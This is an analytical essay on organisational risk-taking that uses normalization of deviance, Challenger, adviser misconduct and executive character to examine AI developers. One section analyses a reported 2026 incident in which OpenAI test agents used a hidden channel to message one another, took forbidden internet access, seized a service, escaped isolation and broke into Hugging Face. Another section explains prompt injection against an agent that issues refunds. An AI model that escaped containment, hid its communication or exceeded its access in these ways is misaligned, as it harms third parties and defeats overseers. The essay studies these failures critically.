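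Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people may instead say a catastrophe is likely without really expecting it. They see a "missing mood" in executives who speak calmly about human extinction, without grief or any desperate effort to prevent it. Coxon similarly thought that many staff at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Such people would not need a justification, because the danger would not feel real enough to trouble them. However, calmness is poor evidence of what anyone believes, since surgeons and soldiers also learn to speak calmly about death.

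Some critics think the public agreement changed nothing. The blogger paddo argues that Amodei agreed with Coxon about the problem but proposed the opposite remedy, since Coxon had raised the idea of a temporary ban on making models more capable and Amodei's proposals did not include halting training. Amodei would answer that a slower pace, checked by outside evaluators, is a real remedy. The computer scientist Cal Newport doubts that today's kind of AI could cause extinction, but finds it outrageous that people who believe it could are still developing it. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argues that the danger comes mainly from agents that run for days without supervision and have hacking tools and few restrictions. He thinks companies could stop developing these agents while losing almost none of their projected revenue. If he is right, the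 defence of necessity fails, because a safer alternative was available. But developers sell agents for long and complicated tasks, so he may underestimate the revenue they would lose.

Researchers could learn more about rationalization by asking employees, when they join a developer, to record in confidence how likely a catastrophe would have to be, or what the company would have to do, for them to leave. Suppose a recruit writes that she would resign if she thought the risk was above 5 percent, but two years later she puts it at 10 percent and has stayed. She may have a good reason if she has since learned something relevant, such as evidence that her team's work makes models safer. If her limit has simply risen along with her estimate of the risk, she is probably rationalizing her decision to stay.

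## Gradual acceptance of warning signs

People need a rationalization only if they sense that they are doing something wrong. Diane Vaughan, who coined the term "normalization of deviance", argued that many people in organisations never sense this, because warning signs they have seen many times have become part of ordinary work. She developed the theory by studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board.

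### The Challenger launch

Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's solid rocket boosters in segments, with rubber O-rings between them to hold back hot gas. Shortly before the launch, its engineers warned that cold weather could impair the seals and advised against flying below 53°F. Thiokol's managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the shuttle took off at 36°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

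After the Challenger disaster, most people concluded that NASA's managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives. Congress had underfunded the shuttle, so NASA relied on income from launching commercial satellites and wanted to keep to its schedule. This explanation follows the "amoral calculator" model, in which managers break a rule whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. For example, a manager would break a rule to gain $5 million if the fine was $20 million and the chance of being caught was one in ten, because the expected fine would be only $2 million.

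Vaughan chose to study the Challenger launch because NASA seemed to have broken its own rules, but the documents collected for the official investigation changed her mind. She explains in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) that the acts investigators had called violations had followed NASA's procedures. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) therefore treats the disaster as a mistake. If she is right, the launch was risky but did not involve misconduct.

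Vaughan traced decisions about the boosters back to 1977 and found that engineers and managers had repeatedly gone through the same steps:

1. A booster came back with damage that nobody had predicted, and the engineers treated it as an increased risk.
2. They found a cause that seemed particular to that flight, fixed it, and calculated that the boosters could tolerate the damage.
3. They officially classed the boosters as an "Acceptable Risk" and recommended the next launch.
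4. The shuttle returned safely, often with no damage to the boosters at all.
5. When new damage appeared, the engineers judged it against what they had already accepted.

These small steps can add up quickly. Suppose engineers accept any damage up to 20 percent worse than the worst they have accepted before. After four such decisions, they could be accepting about twice as much damage as at the start (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 2.07), and after ten, about six times as much. A fixed limit of 20 percent above the original level would have stopped this increase at the second decision.

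The engineers had reasons not to see a pattern. The shuttle was a new design that NASA meant to reuse, so everyone expected some damage after each flight. Most flights had no booster problems, and the problems that did occur seemed random. Stopping flights long enough to understand the boosters fully would also have been expensive. The engineers had followed every procedure, which reassured them that their conclusions were correct.

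People outside the group could do little to correct it. The shuttle had 60 million parts, and senior reviewers relied on the booster engineers to tell them which problems mattered. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy", meaning that an organisation's size and division of labour hide information even when nobody tries to conceal it.

The final evening is harder to explain as gradual acceptance, because Thiokol's engineers did recognise a danger and recommended against launching. They presented their case in a teleconference of 34 people at three sites. NASA's managers found errors in their charts and challenged them harshly. Thiokol's managers then left the call to confer and came back in favour of launching.

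Vaughan argues that years of accepting damage had settled what everyone thought the boosters could survive. The engineers had to support a delay with the kind of numerical proof that NASA normally required for a launch. All but one of them left the meeting expecting further damage but not a catastrophe, and the one who feared one had kept quiet because under NASA's customs he had no right to speak. This explains why so many people thought the risk was tolerable. It explains less convincingly why Thiokol's managers reversed their own engineers' advice within one evening, which looks more like a response to pressure from a client. Vaughan agrees that production pressure played a critical role, but she thinks it mostly shaped what seemed reasonable to people before they consciously weighed anything.

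### Normalization, rationalization and plain error

Vaughan contrasts her theory with Sykes and Matza's techniques of neutralization, in which people know the rule and find an excuse for breaking it. In her theory, many offenders "may never define their behavior as wrong in the first place". Researchers can look for this difference in written records. People who see nothing wrong with an exception to a rule have no reason to hide it, and NASA's engineers presented theirs openly at formal reviews. People who feel guilty about an exception are more likely to word it vaguely or leave it out.

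A practice can become normal to people who still need an excuse for it when someone asks. The executives in the heavy electrical equipment case knew they were breaking the law, and one witness excused the conduct as harmless, but Vaughan points out that they were also following the customs of their industry.

Normalization also overlaps with learning from colleagues, and Vaughan cites Sutherland as a basis for her account. But in Sutherland's theory, a newcomer picks up an attitude that others already hold. Normalization explains how a group could develop that attitude, even if its members wrote the original standard themselves and nobody joined or left.

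Normalization also differs from plain error because it requires people to notice a warning sign, judge it acceptable, and then use that judgment as the standard for the next sign. An engineer who misreads a test result, or never receives it, has not accepted a warning sign.

The theory is sometimes stretched to include poor communication. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of Vaughan's book for people who work on patient safety, attributes the disaster both to knowledge that stayed in separate parts of NASA and to a culture of explaining away unwelcome test results. It calls only the second cause normalization. This narrower meaning is better for testing the theory on AI developers. Nearly every large company has teams that communicate too little, so a theory that counted this as normalization would fit almost any accident.

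### The decisions before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI has published enough dates to compare what its staff did before the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face with what the theory predicts. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability and had turned off some safeguards to measure what they could do. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw or did |
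|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unapproved channel to communicate with other agents, and some forbidden internet access. |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. |
| July 5 | After a service failed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. They shut it down and withdrew the agents' credentials. |
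| July 7 | Hacking tests resumed after repairs. |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems without OpenAI's knowledge. |
| July 19–20 | Another alert led to an investigation, which connected the agents to Hugging Face. |
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed its involvement publicly. |

**The sighting in May.** If the team had come to see such behaviour as normal, we would expect to find messages in which its members compared the new activity with earlier cases that had done no harm. Such an attitude is plausible because AI researchers often see models cheat. OpenAI describes "reward hacking", in which a model finds an unintended way to score well on a task, as a long-standing problem that affects all current frontier language models. Researchers who expect models to cheat might see another instance as routine, much as NASA's engineers expected damage on a reusable shuttle.

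If poor communication was the cause, we would expect the team to have been worried but unable to reach anyone with the authority to act. The evidence for this explanation is better. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents in early July did not know that the agents' message channel existed or see why the agents' communication mattered. But that does not explain why the news didn't reach them. A team might keep quiet because it has no clear place to report a problem, or because it no longer thinks the problem is worth reporting.

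The team may also have seen only part of what was happening, and it could not have come to accept warning signs it never saw. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site for vulnerabilities as early as May. OpenAI acknowledges that agents used exposed Hugging Face credentials that month but says it has no evidence connecting this to the July break-in.

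The advice on June 27 looks most like the Challenger case, since people investigated a warning sign and judged it acceptable. Normalization predicts that the on-call staff relied on earlier harmless cases. If they were under time pressure, they would probably have mentioned the downsides of interrupting the test. If they lacked experience with this kind of incident, they would probably have tried to fit it into a familiar category. One was available, because a test of hacking ability can be expected to set off security alarms, so staff could easily have assumed that the agents were just doing their task.

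OpenAI has not said why staff gave this advice. It says that such behaviour does "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories", which makes inexperience the more likely explanation. The company also calls the break-in the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorization, so nobody on call could have handled one before. Without evidence that staff had already accepted several similar alerts, what happened on June 27 is better described as a single misjudgment than as normalization.

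**The shutdown and restart in July.** Within two days, staff shut the service down, withdrew credentials and reported the flaw to the software's maker. This is evidence against normalization, because a group that had come to accept agents taking over its systems would not have responded this way. But CyberScoop's *OpenAI* points out that staff acted only after the service had failed, and the tests in June had continued despite agents' unapproved communication.

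The restart resembles the shuttle programme more closely. NASA's engineers found a cause for each problem, fixed it and flew again without asking why problems kept appearing. OpenAI's responders closed the route the agents had used, but the agents still had a tendency to look for another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the wider implications of the agents' message channel and internet access were "not yet understood" when the tests resumed.

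Poor communication explains this at least as well. Two groups inside OpenAI, the team in May and the responders of June 27, had found that agents were exchanging messages, but the leaders handling the July compromise did not know this. If those leaders had known about both findings and restarted the tests anyway, normalization would be a much better explanation.

Nobody at OpenAI knew about the break-in between July 11 and 13, so nobody there could have judged it acceptable. Forlini (2026) emphasises in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test. OpenAI already used automated monitors to read models' reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before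 the agents breached Hugging Face.

The amoral calculator model explains this case poorly. After Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had attacked it, OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. A company that knew it was responsible would probably not have started by asking this, unless it was pretending not to know. OpenAI disclosed its role two days after the July 19 alert. This quick disclosure is weaker evidence of good faith, because Hugging Face had already found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation and might have identified the company anyway.

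### Warnings about monitoring

The decision to run these tests without the monitors may matter more than any later decision. Normalization predicts that OpenAI had run many such tests without trouble, so nobody saw the missing monitors as an exception, whereas incentive pressure predicts that someone proposed closer monitoring and managers rejected it to save time.

A *New York Times* article of September 29, 2026 supports the second prediction. According to its opening passage, reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), two employees emailed top executives months before the incident to warn that new models were not being properly monitored during testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models would come out on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures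 after their warning. A month before the article, OpenAI had given other reasons for the incident, saying that it had tested and validated the isolated environment, that the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws, and that weaknesses in how it passed on early warnings had contributed.

If the *Times* is right, at least two people had not come to see the lack of monitoring as normal. The executives also reportedly cited the schedule rather than claiming that such tests had always been safe. Their answer could still fit Vaughan's theory, since people who already think a risk is small will find a deadline more persuasive. To tell whether it does, researchers would need to know whether the executives believed that the employees had described a serious danger.

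Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, thinks the answer is simpler. He calls OpenAI a "greedy company" and compares the case to the Ford Pinto, a car that Ford kept producing after its officials had weighed the cost of a safer design against the deaths it would prevent, valuing each life at $200,000. Many people cite the Pinto as a textbook case of amoral calculation, but Vaughan quotes Frank Cullen, a leading researcher on the case, who thought Ford's managers may have seen the decision as "simply good business" by the standards of their company and industry. Even a written cost-benefit calculation therefore does not prove that the people who made it thought they were doing wrong.

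The evidence from OpenAI favours poor communication and inexperience as explanations for the decisions of May to July, and time pressure as the explanation for the missing monitors if the employees' account is accurate. Normalization remains a possible explanation for the May sighting and the quick restart. But the known events cover about six weeks and involve several groups of people, whereas the booster engineers at NASA revised their own standard over years.

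### Hindsight and the problem of a single case

Anyone who knows the outcome can pick out the events that led to it and make them look like a steady decline. OpenAI mentions hindsight in both of its accounts of August 26, 2026, but draws different conclusions from it. In the technical report, OpenAI says that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, which means only that one was possible. In the shorter post, it says that they "should have", admitting that staff ought to have responded earlier.

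Whether staff should have stopped the test depends partly on how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. Suppose on-call staff receive 200 alerts like the one on June 27 in a year, and only one comes before a serious incident. Stopping every test would mean 199 unnecessary interruptions. That might still be worthwhile if the incident is bad enough, but staff who let a test continue would not be obviously careless. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says that the company "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. That is true of the signs that later proved important, but judging the staff fairly would also require looking at the signs that came to nothing.

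Vaughan reduced this problem by relying on documents written before the disaster, including risk assessments and engineering reports, which showed what the engineers thought at the time. The investigators still benefited from hindsight. After the disaster, two of them charted temperature against booster damage for all earlier launches and found a clear relationship. The engineers had the same data the night before the launch, but nobody had thought to make that chart.

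Researchers could apply a similar check to an AI developer by giving experienced responders the June 27 file and files on harmless alerts, without telling them which was which. If most would have stopped the test, the original advice was poor even without hindsight. If they could not tell the files apart, the signal was weaker than it now looks. Outside investigators have not done this for OpenAI's early decisions because, as Forlini reports, OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13.

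A single case also cannot show that an organisation's standards were falling. Vaughan accepts the need for caution in generalising from one case, though she argues that other research supports her theory. In 2003, NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after foam struck its wing during launch, and the official investigation reached similar findings to hers on Challenger. This makes the theory more credible for NASA, but Vaughan sat on the investigating board, so its conclusions were not fully independent of hers. Researchers also studied both flights because they ended in disaster, and the same process might be just as common in programmes that never have one.

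Evidence against the amoral calculator model is not necessarily evidence for normalization. Vaughan cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, only two of which showed a careful weighing of costs and benefits. The other 15 could have resulted from incompetence, confusion about the rules or other causes.

Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta also said that their models had hacked real systems during testing before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta may all have been relaxing their standards, but their models may also have become able to escape test environments at about the same time. Anthropic and Meta may have found their incidents because OpenAI's disclosure prompted them to look. Anthropic's first review missed one incident, which suggests poor detection rather than gradual acceptance, because reviewers could not have accepted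 something they had overlooked. Lemieux and Abouzeid's caution about having only one episode per organisation therefore still applies.

### Trust in unreliable outputs

In an essay quoted in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025), the security researcher Johann Rehberger argues that companies are coming to treat the outputs of language models as reliable, although they know that the models sometimes ignore instructions or make things up. Companies let these outputs trigger important actions, and usually nothing goes wrong. Over time they relax or drop human checks because "it worked last time". Rehberger says that they then mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security.

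A company might use an AI agent to read customers' emails and issue refunds, with an employee approving every refund at first. After 300 refunds without a mistake, the company might drop this check. But an agent that makes mistakes on 1 percent of refunds has about a 5 percent chance of issuing 300 without one (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). At that rate, it would make about 1,000 mistakes in a year of 100,000 refunds.

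Attackers make past success even less informative. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that the model will read, such as an email telling the agent to send money elsewhere. If none of the first 300 emails contained such instructions, the company has learned almost nothing about how its agent would respond to them. Willison, a software developer, worries that nobody will take these attacks seriously until one causes major economic harm and makes headlines.

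A company could reply that it dropped the check because models have improved. That would be ordinary learning from experience, like no longer supervising a new colleague who has proved competent. The strength of this reply depends on how the company gained its confidence. Hundreds of simulated attacks could have exposed a weakness, so the agent's resistance to them would support the reply. If the company merely counted days without an accident, Rehberger's description fits.

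His claim is also about change over time, which examples of misplaced trust alone cannot establish. Some companies may have trusted model outputs too much from the beginning. Others may know the danger and accept it because their rivals offer the same features, which would be incentive pressure. Luu (2015), in *Normalization of deviance*, made a similar argument about the software industry using anecdotes from his own career, long before companies gave language models control over things like refunds. If he was right, AI companies may have inherited some of these habits from the industry where many of their engineers trained.

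The Hugging Face incident supports Rehberger only in part. OpenAI put its agents in an isolated environment, so it did not assume that they would behave well. It wrongly trusted the isolation, which it had tested but which the agents had already got past in May.

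## Individual malice and bad character

Pressure, learning, rationalization and normalization can all lead decent people to take serious risks. Explanations based on individual malice instead depend on something unusual about the people involved. Critics who blame a company's conduct on bad people can mean several things.

### Five meanings of "bad people"

Lawmakers once had the same difficulty with words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning, as Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* notes. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, proposed four clearer terms in its *Model Penal Code* of 1962, a template for state legislatures. From most to least culpable, they are:

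- **Purpose:** the person's conscious aim is to cause the harm.
- **Knowledge:** the person is practically certain that the harm will follow, whether or not they want it.
- **Recklessness:** the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of harm.
- **Negligence:** the person should be aware of such a risk but is not.

Recklessness and negligence also require a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved in the same situation.

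Suppose a safety test finds that a new model gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent in 6 of 100 attempts. An executive reads the result and approves the launch. She could be a bad person in any of five ways.

| What the executive thinks or does | Kind of badness | Culpability for any deaths |
|---|---|---|
| She hopes that someone will use the instructions. | Intent to harm | Purpose |
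| She is practically certain that someone will die, but wants the revenue. | Knowing wrongdoing for gain | Knowledge |
| She thinks deaths are possible and has no good reason to take the chance, but wants to keep the launch date. | Recklessness | Recklessness |
| She tells the board that the model passed. | Dishonesty | Depends on what she expects to happen |
| She skims the result without caring what it means and never notices the danger. | Indifference | Negligence |

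Dishonesty has no fixed place on the scale of culpability because it concerns what an executive says, not the harm she expects. She might lie to the board because she believes the test was faulty and the model is safe. Indifference can also go with more than one degree of culpability. If she notices the danger but doesn't care, she is reckless.

The same executive can have different degrees of culpability for different parts of an offence. She might know that the company's safety framework forbids the launch but be only reckless about whether it will cause deaths. Refusing to look at the evidence would not necessarily protect her, because under the Code people count as knowing a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it is true, unless they actually believe it is false. An executive who leaves the report unopened because she strongly suspects that the model failed could therefore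 count as knowing that it failed.

Developers and their critics are most likely to disagree about recklessness, because taking a risk is reckless only if the risk is unjustifiable. An executive who believes that a careless rival would otherwise take the market will say that her risk was justified. Her sincere belief is not enough, because the standard is how a law-abiding person would have acted with the same information. But if her argument about the rival is sound, she was not reckless, even if the launch turns out badly.

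These degrees describe one decision, and almost anyone might make one reckless decision under enough pressure. To show that character was the cause, researchers need evidence that the same people behave badly repeatedly, or in different parts of their lives, while others in the same position do not.

### Repeat offenders among financial advisers

Public disciplinary records make it possible to follow individual financial advisers in the United States for years. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) covers the records of about 1.2 million advisers from 2005 to 2015. It counts only six of the regulator's 23 disclosure categories as misconduct, including settled customer complaints and final regulatory or criminal decisions. About 7 percent of advisers had at least one such record.

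In an average year, 0.6 percent of financial advisers received a new misconduct record. Advisers who already had one were about five times as likely to receive another. The difference remained when Egan and colleagues compared advisers at the same firm in the same county and year, so neither a firm's pay scheme nor the local economy can explain it. Among registered advisers with any record, 27 percent had two or more. If misconduct were random, the figure would be about 2 percent. Medical malpractice affects more than half of US physicians at some point, so it looks much more like bad luck.

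The character explanation predicts this concentration, but most new misconduct comes from people with clean records. If the 7.28 percent of advisers with a record are five times as likely as average to offend, they account for roughly 36 percent of new cases (7.28 × 5 = 36.4). Banning all of them would therefore leave nearly two thirds of new cases.

An offender's risk of further misconduct also falls over time. In the first year after a misconduct record, 11 percent of advisers receive another, compared with about 4 percent in the fifth year and 1.5 percent in the ninth. If a fixed trait caused the misconduct, the risk should not fall so much, although the worst offenders may have left the industry by then. Egan and colleagues also caution that some of the early repeats may be a single episode that produced several records.

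Misconduct rates also differ between firms. More than one in seven advisers at Oppenheimer & Co. had a misconduct record, compared with about one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors. Advisers were more than twice as likely to offend if their firm's executives and officers had records. About half of offenders lose their jobs, and 44 percent of those find another in the industry within a year, often at a firm that employs many other offenders. Some of what looks like bad character may therefore be a habit that advisers learned at one firm and took to the next, which would fit the merger study by Dimmock and colleagues.

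### Executives' personalities and private lives

Researchers know less about the people who run companies. In *Profiling White-Collar Criminals*, Bethune (2015) writes that the biggest gap in knowledge about white-collar crime is arguably how individuals differ.

Popular writing often attributes corporate misconduct to "corporate psychopaths". The usual source is *Corporate Psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare, 2010), which studied 203 managers and other professionals whom seven US companies had chosen for management training. Babiak, a consultant to the companies, rated each person on a checklist of 20 items such as superficial charm, lying, lack of remorse and impulsiveness. Scores can range from 0 to 40, and researchers commonly treat 30 as the threshold for psychopathy.

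Eight of the 203, or 3.9 percent, reached that threshold, while four fifths of the group scored 3 or less. When Babiak and colleagues converted the scores to a shorter version of the checklist, 3 percent of the corporate group reached the equivalent threshold, compared with 0.2 percent of a general community sample. Co-workers tended to rate high scorers as good communicators but poor team players, and bosses gave them worse performance reviews.

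These results provide little evidence about misconduct, because Babiak and colleagues did not measure whether anyone had broken a rule. Two high scorers got into trouble during the study, one for quarrelling with his boss and the other for poor technical work. The sample was not random, and a single rater who knew the participants produced all the scores. The study also gives weak support to the idea that psychopaths rise to the top. The British Psychological Society has summarised it as finding that high scorers tended to hold higher positions, but the correlation between score and rank was 0.02, which is practically zero.

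If psychopathy were a major cause of corporate crime, it should be easy to find among the executives behind the most notorious frauds. Günter Stahl and two colleagues applied the same checklist to six chief executives known for their involvement in historic frauds. They found little truth in the cliché of the "monster in pinstripes", according to WU Vienna's *Psychopaths in the C-Suite*. Six cases are too few to estimate how common psychopathy is among such executives, but they are the people the public most readily calls psychopaths.

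Better evidence for the importance of character comes from executives' lives outside work. Davidson, Dey and Smith (2014), in *Executives’ ‘Off-the-Job’ Behavior, Corporate Culture, and Financial Reporting Risk*, ran background checks on chief executives and chief financial officers for legal offences ranging from traffic violations to drunk driving and domestic violence. They took these offences as signs of low self-control and disregard for the law. The US markets regulator was more likely to name executives with such records as participants in accounting fraud. Other people at the company were no more likely to commit fraud under a chief executive with a record, so the effect seems limited to the individual.

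Davidson and colleagues found a different pattern for chief executives who owned expensive cars, boats or houses. These executives were no more likely to commit fraud themselves, but fraud by other insiders and accounting errors were more common at their companies. The gap widened the longer they stayed in charge. Some evidence linked the rising risk of fraud to larger share-based rewards and weaker board monitoring. A leader's character may therefore matter partly because it changes everyone else's incentives and habits, which makes the effect of character hard to separate from the rival explanations.

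The samples in this study were small because background checks are expensive, and they contained an unusually high proportion of companies with fraud or errors. They also included only misreporting that the regulator had detected and pursued. If investigators look harder at executives with police records, the link will seem stronger than it is. Risk-taking executives may also choose companies that already have weak controls. Davidson and colleagues ran several checks that reduce these last two concerns. Nobody has tested whether a record of drunk driving predicts that an AI executive will break a safety commitment.

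### The testimony about Sam Altman

The most detailed public evidence about the character of an AI executive comes from a trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival developer, accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying the company's nonprofit mission. He also asked the court to remove Altman from OpenAI's leadership.

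Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, confirmed that he wrote a memo to the board in 2023 alleging that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying" and set executives against one another. He wrote it at the board's request and had said earlier that it was 52 pages long, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Helen Toner, a former director, said the board dismissed Altman in November 2023 over a pattern of behaviour "related to his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, paused for a long time and answered "Not always" when asked on video whether she had thought Altman was honest by that autumn.

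Altman rejected this picture of him, testifying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, said that in all his direct experience Altman had been honest with him. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, testified that Altman had been forthright about his conflicts of interest. The Standard also quotes OpenAI's lead lawyer, who accused Musk's team of attempting a "character assassination" instead of presenting evidence for its claims.

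An advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted that finding and dismissed his claims, according to Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict therefore does not settle whether Altman was dishonest.

Three senior people who had worked with Altman testified under oath, and their testimony deserves some weight, but their accounts are not fully independent. Toner said that the board's decision began when Sutskever confided his concerns, and Sutskever said that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". Sutskever also regretted his part in the dismissal and signed a letter supporting Altman's return, which he said was an attempt to save the company. He now runs a competing start-up, but his stake in OpenAI is worth about $7 billion, so he had financial reasons both to damage the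 company and to protect it. Achiam and Taylor have ties to OpenAI that could have made them more favourable to Altman.

Even if the accusations are true, they concern dishonesty towards colleagues and directors, not dangerous launches. Such dishonesty would most likely contribute to risky conduct by weakening oversight, because a board cannot stop a risk that its chief executive has hidden from it. Sutskever said Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AI. To show that it led to risky conduct, researchers would need to identify a particular test or launch that would have gone differently if everyone had known the truth. Murati's own memo to Altman in September 2022 makes a different complaint, that the company's approach was to "do everything and do it fast". Staff at such a company could take serious risks without anyone lying to them.

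### Sexualised images made with Grok

Musk's own company, xAI, faces accusations over its chatbot Grok, which many people have used to cause harm. According to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia, xAI gave all Grok users tools for generating and editing images in December 2025. By January 2026, users were making realistic sexualised images of real people, mostly women, and researchers warned that some images appeared to show children. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans. xAI then limited the tools to paying users. Virginia argues that this "simply made that generation profitable".

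On November 23, 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued several Musk companies, including Grok's developer, now named SpaceX Super Intelligence. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports Virginia's claim that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature". The state alleges that the company removed standard protections to win users for a "lagging product" and told Grok to "assume good intent". It also alleges that the social network X, another Musk company, made misleading statements in January about its new restrictions.

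The company answered that sexual content involving minors is "abhorrent" and that explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place on its services. It said that it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tools, and that it reports offenders to the police.

How culpable anyone at xAI was depends partly on when they learned of the problem. Anyone who foresaw the abuse before the launch and went ahead anyway could have been reckless. Virginia says most major developers had designed their products to prevent sexualised images, so the danger was well known. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges in a separate lawsuit that he repeatedly warned his supervisors that the company was neglecting safety. He says xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety issues to its leaders (Bloomberg's *Former xAI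 Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026)). If Kim is right, at least some managers had heard general warnings about Grok three months before the image tools reached everyone, though the warnings may not have covered those tools.

Thirty-five attorneys general wrote to xAI in January, and after that everyone at the company must have known about the abuse. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that explicit images were still on the platform. If executives kept the tools running while practically certain that users would continue to abuse them, they acted knowingly rather than recklessly. But images can also remain because a company's filters work badly. To tell the difference, a court would need evidence of what executives knew about the filters and which repairs they refused.

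None of these allegations involves a wish to hurt the people in the images. Virginia alleges that the motive was growth, so its case combines knowing wrongdoing with the pressure on a company that is behind its rivals. Former employees have suggested another motive. According to The Decoder, one told The Verge that Musk pushed to make Grok less restricted because he saw safety measures as censorship, and that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company". Musk replied that "everyone's job is safety", according to MEXC's *Everyone’s job is safety* (2026). If the former employee is right about Musk's views, Musk may have acted from conviction, and a person who sincerely opposes a safeguard can remove it without feeling callous or dishonest.

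The states have sued companies under consumer protection law, and no court has yet ruled on their claims. Even if the states win, the judgment might not establish what Musk or any other individual knew or intended.

### When one person can decide

Character should matter most where a few people hold most of the power. Suppose one manager in ten would launch a model despite a failed test. If five independently chosen managers must all consent, the chance that they approve such a launch is one in 100,000 (0.1⁵). If one manager decides alone, the chance is one in ten. Requiring four others to consent may add very little protection if that manager appoints them and can dismiss them.

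Some frontier developers seem closer to the second arrangement. OpenAI's board had the formal power to dismiss Altman and used it in 2023, but it brought him back within a week after much of the staff threatened to leave. Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had both voted against him, lost their board seats. Altman's supporters can fairly say that the staff's loyalty was evidence about his character, since OpenAI's lawyers noted that the vast majority had signed the letter for his return. But that loyalty also meant the board could not make its decision last. At xAI, according to The Decoder, a former employee said, "You survive by shutting up and doing what Elon wants."

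Altman testified that OpenAI's founders did not think one person should control artificial general intelligence (AI with better-than-human abilities), "no matter how good their intents are". He was explaining why he objected to Musk, who had sought control of OpenAI in its early years, but the argument applies equally to any chief executive whom a board cannot remove.

Concentrated power makes a leader's virtues matter too, because a cautious leader can stop a dangerous launch that a reckless one could push through. Supporters of the character explanation should therefore expect companies with powerful leaders to differ more from one another than companies where many people share decisions.

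### Why observers overrate character

People tend to explain what others do by their character, even when the situation explains it better. In a 1967 experiment, the psychologists Edward Jones and Victor Harris showed participants essays for or against Fidel Castro. Participants thought the writers of the favourable essays liked Castro more, even when they knew the writers had been told which side to take. Armstrong's role-play about the drug Panalba suggests that the same mistake is easy to make about company directors. Almost nobody outside the role-play said they would have fought a ban on the drug, but most of the control groups that played the board did.

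Frontier developers with very different leaders have also made similar choices. Four of them relaxed their bans on military use, and three let models reach real systems during testing. OpenAI added safeguards to its video generator Sora after releasing it (eWeek's *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger*), much as xAI did with Grok. The attorneys general who wrote to xAI acknowledged similar problems on other AI platforms but thought Grok deserved "special attention" (Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*).

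Character also poorly explains changes in a single company's conduct. Altman's character presumably did not change between May 2026, when witnesses questioned his honesty in court, and August, when OpenAI paused some of its training. A dishonest person can still be cautious about accidents, so "bad character" is too broad to predict anything unless the explanation specifies which trait matters for which decision.

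The Grok case is harder to explain without referring to particular people. If Virginia is right that most major developers blocked sexualised images and xAI chose not to, competition alone cannot explain the difference. Musk's views are one possible cause. Another is that xAI was behind and had more to gain from a feature its rivals refused to offer.

Blaming individuals can also suit a company. In February 2025, xAI's engineering chief, Igor Babuschkin, blamed a former OpenAI employee for an instruction that stopped Grok from using sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. He said Musk "was not involved at any point" (Fortune, 2025). In July 2026, xAI sued a man in South Carolina for allegedly using Grok to create child sexual abuse material, while facing lawsuits that blamed the company (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*).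 Even if both accusations are correct, a single employee could change Grok's instructions only if nobody checked the change first, and a user can make illegal images only with a tool that produces them.

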